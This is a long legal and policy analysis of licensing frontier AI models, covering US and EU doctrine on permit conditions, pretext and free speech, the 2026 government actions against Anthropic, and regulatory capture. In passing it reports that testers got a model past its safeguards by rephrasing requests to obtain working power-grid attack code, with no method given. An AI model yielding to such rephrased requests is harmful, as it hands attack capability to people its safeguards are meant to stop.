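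A connected condition can still demand too much. Florence Dolan wanted to enlarge her plumbing and electrical supply store in Oregon, as Gillman, Graber and Whittington recount in *Dolan v. City of Tigard*. The city required her to use part of her land for drainage along a creek and part for a pedestrian and bicycle path. It had legitimate concerns about flooding and traffic, which a bigger store might worsen. But according to the summary of the 1994 ruling in the Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *Constitutional Law Cases*, the city never explained why flood control needed a public greenway instead of a private one. It also said that the path "could" offset some of the extra traffic, but didn't show how much. The court required "rough proportionality" between a condition and the effects of the project.

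In 2013 the court extended the test to demands for money and to permit refusals made because the applicant rejected the officials' terms. In 2024 it extended the test to conditions set by legislatures, as Justia's *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024) reports. George Sheetz had paid a $23,420 traffic fee, set by a county schedule, for permission to put up a small prefabricated house. The court did not decide how closely a fee for a whole class of projects must match the effects of each project.

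These cases concern land and rest on the constitutional rule that the government must pay for property it takes, so a developer would have to persuade a court to extend them to AI licences. But their reasoning applies well there. The court worries that an owner who badly wants a permit will accept almost any demand, and a company with a finished model and waiting customers is under even more pressure than a homeowner seeking a building permit.

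### Wrong purpose: pretext and pressure

A pretext is a stated reason, valid on its face, that is not the real reason for a decision. The leading American case is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. He said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But the evidence showed that Ross had wanted the question since taking office, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Justice Department made its request only after Ross had approached the attorney general.

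In Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), the Supreme Court held that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had the power to add a citizenship question to the census and that the evidence before him could have justified doing so. It still sent the decision back because his explanation, that the question would help enforce the Voting Rights Act, seemed contrived. A regulator can therefore lose even if it has the power to act and gives a plausible reason, if that reason is not its real one. However, the court said that judges should not reject a genuine reason merely because an official had other, unstated ones. A regulator that really feared a model's cyber capabilities would probably win even if it was also pleased to hurt the developer.

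Officials can also misuse a power without making a formal decision. *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, a former head of New York's Department of Financial Services, which will administer the state's frontier AI law. As head, she urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties with gun groups after a school shooting in 2018. The association alleged that she also told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that the department would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with such groups.

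The justices unanimously held that the alleged conduct, if it occurred, violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. An official may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not use regulatory threats to punish or suppress its speech. It made no difference that some of the insurance violations were real. The ruling only allowed the lawsuit to continue, so it did not establish what Vullo had said. Under this ruling, an AI developer could sue over a regulator's private threat, even if the regulator never wrote an improper condition into a licence.

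### The European Union's tests

European Union law has a counterpart to each American test. Under the principle of conferral, the Union may act only within the powers its member states have given it by treaty. In 2000 the European Court of Justice annulled a directive that banned most tobacco advertising. The Union had relied on its power to improve the internal market, but banning advertisements on ashtrays and café parasols did little for trade between countries.

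Proportionality is broader than the American test for permit conditions because it applies to every kind of EU measure. A measure must be suitable for its aim, restrict people no more than necessary, and not impose burdens out of proportion to that aim. If the European Commission used its power under the AI Act to demand a model's withdrawal, the developer could argue that a software fix would have been enough. An American developer challenging an outright refusal of a license could not rely on *Nollan* to make the same argument.

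The Union's treaties also name "misuse of powers" as a ground for annulling a decision. In *Giuffrida v Council* (1976), the court annulled an appointment because the Council of the European Communities had held a competition for a senior post with the real aim of promoting an official who was already doing the job. A challenger needs objective, relevant and consistent evidence that a decision's main purpose was not the stated one. Such evidence is hard to find unless officials were careless, so although the European test is clearer than the American one, it is not much easier to meet.

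### Four licence conditions

Suppose Congress also lets the agency in the bookkeeping case attach conditions to a licence, provided they reduce the danger of biological attack or cyberattack. The agency is willing to license a new model on four conditions.

| Condition | Subject | Means | Purpose | Could Congress authorise it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a cyber weakness | Within the statute | Connected and proportionate | Safety | Yes |
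| Store the weights securely | Probably within the statute | Connected, but the standard may be too strict | Safety | Yes |
| Pay 5% of revenue to the treasury | Outside the statute | Unconnected | Raising money | Yes, as a tax, but not on exports |
| Stop the model criticising officials | Outside the statute | Unconnected | Suppressing criticism | No |

The first condition is easy to justify. The agency's testers found that users could get the model to write working attacks on power-grid software by rephrasing their requests. The agency could refuse to license the model because of this danger, so it may instead ask the developer to remove the danger. It should leave the choice of method to the developer. Mark and Scher note that safety training can have poorly understood side effects, including on a model's political bias, so an official who dictated the training could change far more about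 the model than this weakness.

Secure storage is also closely connected to the danger, because a thief could use stolen weights without the developer's safeguards. Smith suggests limiting who can access a model, running programmes to detect disloyal staff, and building protection into the hardware. A court could still ask whether the statute covers theft from the developer, so Congress should mention theft in the text.

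Whether the condition is proportionate depends on the security standard it sets. If no company can meet that standard, the condition is in effect a refusal, and the agency should have to justify it as one. The same is true if the developer wants to publish the weights, because it cannot also keep them secret.

The revenue condition fails all three tests. Suppose the agency spends $4 million on testing and supervising a model that earns $2 billion. A $4 million fee would match the cost of that work. Five per cent of revenue would be $100 million, 25 times as much, and paying it would make the model no safer. The agency could tie the charge more closely to safety by spending the money on protecting power grids, but it would still need clear permission to collect it.

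Congress could give that permission. In 1976 the Supreme Court let a president charge licence fees on imported oil under a statute that mentioned duties and gave him wide discretion. But the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, as the Supreme Court pointed out in the tariff case, so even Congress could not use export licences to raise tax revenue. This matters because the United States has made some export licences for AI chips conditional on receiving a share of the revenue.

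The fourth condition, a ban on criticising officials, is unrelated to either danger, and Congress could not authorise it because it discriminates against a viewpoint. Mark and Scher call it censorship when DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, declines to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests and suggests another topic. They see stopping a model from giving instructions for a biological weapon as more like regulating conduct.

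An American official would be unlikely to write the fourth condition so plainly. The official might instead require the model "not to undermine confidence in public institutions", or put nothing in writing and delay the application until the developer inferred the demand and complied. The developer could sue under *Vullo* over an implied demand, but would have to prove that someone had made it.

### Does the Constitution allow a model licence at all?

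Even a licence that passes these tests might violate the First Amendment if a model is a form of speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or the output of a language model is speech. Mark and Scher examine the training code, the weights and the outputs separately.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training code, because engineers write it, read it and discuss it. They rely partly on a 1990s case about Daniel Bernstein, who needed a government licence to publish an encryption program he had written as an academic. A federal appeals court treated his readable source code as expression but did not extend this to object code, the version that only a machine reads. The decision isn't binding today. Mark and Scher think weights resemble object code and so probably have no protection, since people don't express ideas to each other by listing a trillion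 parameters.

They expect courts to protect outputs as the speech of the person using the model. The model itself would have no rights as a speaker, at least for now.

Opponents of licensing reply that this division is artificial. A skyscraper has functional structural plans and an expressive façade, but the function of a language model is to produce language. If the government stops people from obtaining the model, it also stops what they would have said with it and what others would have read. The Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda, so the right to receive speech does not depend on who produced it. Developers could add that they choose how a model answers contested questions. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to show as expression, and a developer's choices look similar.

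The comparison between weights and object code is also weaker than it seems. Nobody can read a music file either, yet a ban on publishing one would restrict speech. Mark and Scher could answer that a music file reproduces what a musician has already expressed, while weights can produce text that nobody has written or chosen. That difference matters less when a developer has deliberately trained a model to express certain views.

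A narrow licence could survive even if the opponents are right. Courts sometimes allow officials to require permission before speech, on four conditions:

1. The standards for granting permission are clear.
2. Officials decide promptly.
3. The applicant can go to court.
4. The government bears the burden of justifying a refusal.

The White House framework of August 2026 would fail the first condition if it became compulsory, because its standards are secret.

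The courts would also examine the content of the tests. If a test restricts particular subjects, such as instructions for making a pathogen, the government must show that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think it could. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid a group to teach peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations without proving that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher expect biological weapons to fit this precedent better than loss of control over AI, which some judges may find too abstract.

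If weights have no protection, a developer loses most of these safeguards when an agency refuses to license its model for an honest but weak reason. It still has its defence against the fourth condition, because that condition targets what the model says to users.

The Constitution also requires due process, meaning a fair procedure, before the government takes away someone's property. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether the driver might be at fault. Mark and Scher infer that a developer might be entitled to a hearing before it loses a licence. In an emergency, the hearing can come afterwards. Officials may seize diseased food before hearing from its owner, and could probably do the same with a model that posed an imminent danger.

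A developer that has never held a licence has a weaker due process claim, because due process protects only what a person is already entitled to. Mark and Scher advise legislators to let licences lapse unless the developer renews them, so that nobody gains a permanent entitlement. That would make a dangerous model easier to remove, but it would also give officials a chance to demand concessions at every renewal, and a short licence could undo much of the protection of a hearing.

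### What courts do badly

Courts are slow. The Supreme Court suspended the Clean Power Plan in 2016, before it took effect, but did not rule on its legality until 2022. The tariffs stayed in force during the litigation, and the government had collected more than $130 billion by the time it lost, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The government imposed replacement tariffs under another statute within hours. A developer earns back much of a model's cost in a few months, so winning in court after a year may be worth very little to it. Judges can issue a temporary order much sooner, but they will be reluctant to allow something as irreversible as the release of open weights while a case continues.

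Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI agency from the usual duty to publish proposed rules and answer public comments, which can take many months. The exemption would help the agency keep up with the technology, but it would also make the agency harder to check, because a judge would not have the explanations published in that process to compare with its decisions.

Secret evidence makes the imbalance worse. In criminal cases, secrecy can hurt the government because prosecutors sometimes drop charges rather than reveal classified information at trial. A licensing agency doesn't face that choice, because its refusal stands by default. The June 2026 order already uses a classified benchmark to identify covered models. If an agency refused a model because of its score on such a benchmark, a judge might read the results in private, but the developer's experts could not point out flaws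 in a test they had never seen. A judge without technical training will rarely overrule an agency that warns of an attack on the power grid.

A pretext is hardest for judges to detect when officials have built a good record to support it. In the census case, the challengers had emails and a revealing sequence of events. A more careful official would have asked for the supporting evidence first and never mentioned the real aim. When a law affects only economic interests, judges don't look for the real aim and will accept any legitimate reason the legislature could have had. An agency, by contrast, has to give its own reasons, but it can prepare them in advance.

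An imperfect safety test makes it easy for an official to create a pretext for refusing a license. Suppose the test wrongly flags a safe model 5% of the time. An official who wanted to refuse a critic's safe model could keep ordering tests until the model failed one. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one failure in 14 tests would be 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%. The official could then cite a genuine result from an approved test. To detect this, a judge would need to know how many tests the model had passed, and how many the agency had given to other companies' models.

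A developer could also argue that the agency had singled it out. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court allowed such a claim by a homeowner. Her village had demanded a 33-foot strip of land to connect her to the water supply, but only 15 feet from her neighbours. Mark and Scher think a developer is very unlikely to win on this ground. There are only a few frontier developers, and their models differ in so many ways that an agency can nearly always find a reason to treat one differently.

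## The United States restrictions on AI models in 2026

In 2026 the United States government twice singled out Anthropic, a frontier AI developer. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and in June the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off every foreign user of its two newest models. Congress had not given anyone the power to license frontier models, so officials relied on older laws about military purchasing and exports. OpenAI also limited the launch of a new model at officials' request.

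### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. By Anthropic's account, the letter required it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

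The government and Anthropic agree that a tester found a way round Fable's safeguards, but they disagree about how much this mattered. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the government's account. He said that a partner both sides trusted, reportedly Amazon, had shown that the bypass could help make a cyber weapon work. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

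Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only a few minor weaknesses. It said the government had known about them before Fable's release and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, shared them.

If that is true, it is a better argument for treating the companies equally than for leaving Fable unrestricted, since a weakness that two models share may be dangerous in both. But according to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities.

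The government later allowed certain named organisations to use the models again. It withdrew the order on 30 June, 18 days after sending the letter.

### The legal basis

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The legal argument behind it has four steps:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of technology that has both civilian and military uses.
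2. The department may send a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export.
3. Two provisions allow such a letter about Fable and Mythos. One, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns exports for military intelligence. The other, 50 U.S.C. § 4817, concerns interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.
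4. Giving a foreign national access to a model is an export.

The Commerce Department has often sent "is informed" letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and they take effect without the usual public comment period. But those letters dealt with particular customers, while the June order covered every foreign national in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes that breadth as unprecedented.

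The military-intelligence regulation is an odd basis for such a broad order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation concerns users from a defined group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The letter also covered people outside that group, such as a schoolteacher in Canada, and Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses it had in mind.

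Scholars' main doubt is whether giving someone access to a model counts as an export. Someone who uses a hosted model sends a question to the company's servers and gets an answer, but the weights stay on the servers. Under the export rules, a "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. But the Commerce Department explained in 2016 that the mere ability to access a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

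Commerce could answer that foreign rivals can copy a model by distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often warned about this. But ordinary software carries a similar risk, because an engineer can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from its object code. The export rules still don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

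Rozenshtein suggests another route. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If software for cyberattacks is a controlled item, a model's instructions for building it might count as technology. This reasoning would justify controlling dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, and the two sides disagree about whether they could. Commerce's letter, however, restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular kinds of answer.

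Export law fits the weights better, because anyone with a copy can run the model. But a control on the weights alone would have affected none of Anthropic's ordinary customers, only its foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards. The Trump administration had also rescinded, in May 2025, a Biden administration rule that put model weights on the export control list, so Commerce had given up the legal tool that came closest to fitting the case.

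On 15 June, Rozenshtein judged that the government had at least a plausible legal framework, unlike in its supply chain dispute with Anthropic. Bloomberg did not publish the letter until the next day, so Rozenshtein was assessing export law in general without knowing which provisions Commerce had cited. Harvard Law Review had the letter's text and found the legal backing "novel and uncertain", so its judgement deserves more weight.

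On 23 June, a company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order. It argued that access to a hosted model is not a release of technology, and that a model's answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some trade controls. The government withdrew the order a week later. Courts rarely rule on an order that is no longer in force, so this lawsuit may never settle whether access is an export.

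### Did the Commerce Department overreach?

The order concerned foreign access to American technology, which the Commerce Department can regulate only if access is an export. Americans also lost access to the models, although the letter did not require that and export law gives the department no authority over what Americans use at home. Anthropic could not separate its foreign users from the rest, and the public record doesn't show whether officials knew this.

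The restriction did not fit the danger well. An American criminal could have used the same bypass as a foreign spy, but the letter, read literally, did not restrict Americans' access. Repairing the safeguard would have dealt with both. But if Sacks is right that Anthropic had refused to repair it, officials tried that more proportionate step first, then used a law about foreigners because they had none that covered dangerous models.

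The evidence about the order's purpose is mixed. The Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. The government's apparent lack of interest in similar models also looks like hostility. But Hegseth doesn't run the Commerce Department, and an outside tester had found a bypass. Under the ruling in the census case, mixed motives alone would not invalidate the order. The quick withdrawal fits either explanation, since officials may have got the repair they wanted or decided that their legal case was weak.

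### OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6

About two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Officials issued no order and relied on no statute, so a court would have had little to review. They need no special power to ask a company for a delay, just as they need none to ask a newspaper to hold back a story. A threat behind the request would change this, but even Conner does not report one.

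The July clearance is harder to defend than the request. The White House did not complete its framework for reviewing new models until 3 August, after officials had cleared GPT-5.6. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether the model passed a test, whether OpenAI changed it, or whether officials just had no further objections.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The supply-chain dispute began as an argument over contract terms. American intelligence and defence agencies started using Claude in 2024. Anthropic let the Pentagon use it for offensive cyber operations and foreign-intelligence analysis, but not for the mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. It said Claude was not yet reliable enough to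 kill without human control, and lawmakers had not foreseen the surveillance that AI would make possible.

The Pentagon held that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. Its concern grew after an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in an overseas operation, which press reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, also told the court that Anthropic's leaders said in a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. If his account is accurate, it is the government's strongest point, because a commander in the middle of an operation can't wait for a supplier to respond.

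Anthropic gave evidence that it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the contract's limits. The government did not dispute this. It also did not dispute that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before the designation, that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or treat it as indispensable and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

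Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and forbade anyone who did business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two statutes.

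The Pentagon may buy from whomever it likes, which is different from licensing. Hegseth's ban on commercial activity went much further than procurement, because it would have let one official decide whether many private firms could deal with Anthropic. The government conceded in court that no statute authorised the ban, although Hegseth had not withdrawn it by late August. The Justice Department also described a much narrower rule than the one Hegseth had announced, telling the court that contractors could go on using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

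### One label, two definitions

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. Both statutes let the Pentagon exclude a "supply chain risk", but they define the term differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may create the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
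| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No, according to the majority; the dissent disagreed |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin decided the California case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She read § 3252 as a law against covert acts such as hacking and malicious code. Anthropic had stated its terms openly and refused to change them, and she held that a supplier does not become an adversary by being stubborn or asking awkward questions. The statute also required Hegseth to determine in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. He stated this in writing, but Lin found no sign that anyone had considered an alternative.

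The D.C. Circuit agreed that Anthropic had no hostile motive but held that § 4713 did not require one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. The law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the ruling as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also accepted Hegseth's view that a clean break was better than a slow review of every system that used Claude, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

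A good practical argument for this reading is that if a model refuses an order during a battle, soldiers are in the same danger whatever its developer's motives. The wording also gives the majority some support, since Congress wrote "any person" in one statute and "an adversary" in the other, and "extract data" does not by itself imply malice.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" should take its meaning from the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so cover only subversive or deceptive acts. Lawyers often read lists this way. A by-law against anyone who may "vandalise, maliciously hide or otherwise alter" a road sign would not naturally apply to the council's own painters. Henderson warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced lawful terms officials disliked. At the May hearing,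 she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford 2026, MLex).

The National Law Review article gives examples of how broadly the majority's reading could apply. A software company that can cut off a customer for not paying could "deny" the government its product, and one that can send updates could "manipulate" it. Every AI developer shapes its models' behaviour by training them, so the definition would cover all of them. The government would still have to show that excluding a company was necessary for national security, but judges usually defer to officials on that question.

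The two courts also disagreed about the technical danger. In its original memorandum, the Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Undisputed evidence in California showed that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new version first. The government dropped the claim. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The court also relied on past refusals, although Anthropic had since resolved them.

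Testing would probably catch a new version that refused military tasks. But the Pentagon might then be left with an old model, or with none it could use, so the D.C. Circuit's concern had some basis. However, that concern was about depending on a supplier, and the Pentagon could have addressed it by switching to another one. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

### Retaliation or a contract dispute?

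Judge Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. In it, the government cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason to treat the company as a growing risk. Lin noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April the White House was discussing work with Anthropic on the company's Mythos model. Lin did not think officials would behave this way towards a company they really suspected of sabotage.

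The breadth of the measures also counted against the government, because a fear that Anthropic might tamper with military systems could not explain a permanent ban covering agencies with no national security role, or a boycott by private firms. Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to respond before acting. If officials had shown Anthropic their memorandum, the company could have explained that it had no access to installed models.

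When Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no.

*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the government. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, agrees that officials can't end judicial review just by mentioning national security, but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. He also took part in the dispute, filing a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit.

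The D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation, finding that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute and had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy for AI safety. On due process, the court held that the government needed to act quickly and could hear the company afterwards.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling. That is true of the two definitions, but the findings about retaliation are much harder to reconcile. The courts differed partly because they reviewed different acts. Anthropic's California lawsuit challenged the announcements by Trump and Hegseth, which were full of insults, as well as the formal designation under § 3252. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the other formal designation. But the same people made all these decisions within a week, and it would be strange if their motive had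 changed in that time from punishing a critic to managing a supply chain.

A third explanation, which fits most of the evidence, is that Hegseth may have used the designation mainly to win a negotiation. His ultimatum made it depend on whether Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms. This would explain why Michael was still sending draft terms after the designation, and why the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's earlier criticism. But Congress gave the Pentagon this power to protect its systems, so using it to get a better contract would still be overreach in purpose, even if officials did not care what Anthropic said in public. The memorandum's complaint about the press suggests that they did care, at least by the end.

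### The appeals

Neither ruling is final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the panel turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower purpose.

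On 18 November, the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to accept if § 4713 covers any supplier that decides how its own product behaves. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

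In California, the government had appealed an earlier, temporary injunction that Lin granted in March. The appeals court paused that appeal to wait for the D.C. Circuit, and the appeal was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. For now, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the Pentagon, but other agencies may use Claude.

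Congress could settle part of the dispute. *Dispatch from Anthropic v Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a courtroom report on the website LessWrong, notes that next year's defence bill contained language forbidding the Pentagon to designate an American company for declining contract terms. The Pentagon would still be free to stop buying from such a company.

The delay has affected the two sides differently. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering with military technology during an active conflict. Anthropic could afford to wait, and its reported valuation rose above $900 billion after the exclusion. A start-up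 whose main customer was the Pentagon might have gone out of business before September.

### Do these cases amount to licensing?

Conner and other critics describe the government's conduct as de facto licensing. The Pentagon's designations are weak evidence for this, because Anthropic kept releasing models to the public while the designations were in force. The June order is better evidence, because it imposed a real licence requirement. The requirement was only for exports, but Anthropic could not tell which users it applied to, so in effect it covered the whole market.

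The government's account of June supports the critics more than Anthropic's account does. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw a model, Anthropic refused, and an order followed. Two weeks later, officials made a request to OpenAI. A sensible executive there would have concluded that refusing might bring an order, even if nobody said so. If Anthropic is right that the order was an overreaction or revenge, OpenAI could have hoped that a company on better terms with the administration would be safe.

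Anthropic and OpenAI were both able to release their models soon afterwards, and officials can fairly reply that a good regulator asks before it orders. A food inspector who asks a restaurant to throw out bad meat, and closes the restaurant only if it refuses, has not created a secret licensing system. But the inspector's power comes from a food safety law, and the restaurant can find out what counts as bad meat.

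Still, the events weaken a common argument against a licensing statute, that the government could not block a model without one, because it did so for 18 days. Just Security observes that unless the government accepts broader safety rules, Commerce may have no option but one-off private directives. A statute with published tests and deadlines might give officials less freedom than they had in June. Rozenshtein similarly wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. Only days before the letter arrived, Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but with protections, absent from the June order, against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

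Secrecy makes it much harder to judge the Commerce Department than the Pentagon. The Pentagon filed its entire record on the court's public docket, so Judge Lin could compare its reasons with its emails, but Commerce never had to produce a record for the June order. The most helpful comparison would be how Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 performed when testers tried the same bypass on both. If Fable was much easier to misuse, the government had a good reason to treat Anthropic differently. But if the two were equally weak and officials knew it, safety does not explain why they restricted only one.

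## Capture: when a regulator serves those it should control

The complaint in the 2026 disputes was that officials had been too hard on one company, but a regulator can also be too easy on a whole industry. Capture is the steady diversion of regulation from the public interest to an outside group's interest, through that group's influence. It doesn't require bribery, and it differs from overreach because a captured regulator can stay within its statute. For example, an agency that approves every model it receives may break no law if Congress left approval to its judgement.

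### Stigler's theory

The economist George Stigler gave the idea of regulatory capture its best-known form in 1971, although he never used the phrase in his article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and shape it mainly for their own benefit. An industry can ask the state for subsidies, barriers against new rivals, restrictions on competing products, and fixed prices. Stigler thought established firms usually prefer barriers to subsidies, because newcomers can claim a share of the money. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in a single new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

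Voters tolerate capture because each of them loses little. Stigler estimated that quotas on imported oil cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 per person at the time. Hardly anyone would campaign over $25, but the oil companies had a great deal at stake.

Stigler's main example was the railways' campaign against trucks. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000-pound loads if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. A heavy truck does the same damage to a road however many stations it serves, so the rule makes sense only as protection for the railways.

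Stigler's statistics are less convincing. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where railways mostly carried freight long distances and so had less to fear from trucks, and where more roads had good surfaces. The first two results fit the theory, but the third is weaker evidence because a regulator that cared only about the roads would also have allowed heavier trucks on better ones.

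A licensing requirement for frontier models could keep a rival out of the market altogether, which a weight limit on trucks can't do. Stigler's theory therefore predicts that established developers will want one, or at least try to influence its terms.

### Why a winner is not proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that many scholars diagnose capture as soon as they find someone who gains from a rule. Every regulation makes some people richer and others poorer, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Scholars often cite as evidence of capture an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney assured a railway president that the new Interstate Commerce Commission would come to adopt the railways' point of view, but the letter shows only that Olney expected this to happen.

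Carpenter and Moss ask for three things before anyone claims capture:

1. A statement of the public interest that is definite enough to be challenged.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Deliberate action by the industry that could plausibly have caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Suppose a food regulator requires refrigerated lorries. The large food companies already own them and support the rule, while small companies have to buy them. The large companies gain, but fewer people get food poisoning, so the rule fails the second condition. If the large companies instead persuade the regulator to require a brand of refrigerator that only they own and that keeps food no colder, the rule meets all three conditions.

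The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they sold alcohol illegally on Sundays. The bootleggers' profits didn't weaken the Baptists' argument, but they were a good reason to check the details of the law for profitable exemptions.

The public interest is the hardest part of the test to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests taking it from the statutes Congress has passed. This works when an agency has drifted from its mandate, but not when the industry wrote the mandate, because the agency could then follow the statute faithfully and still serve the industry.

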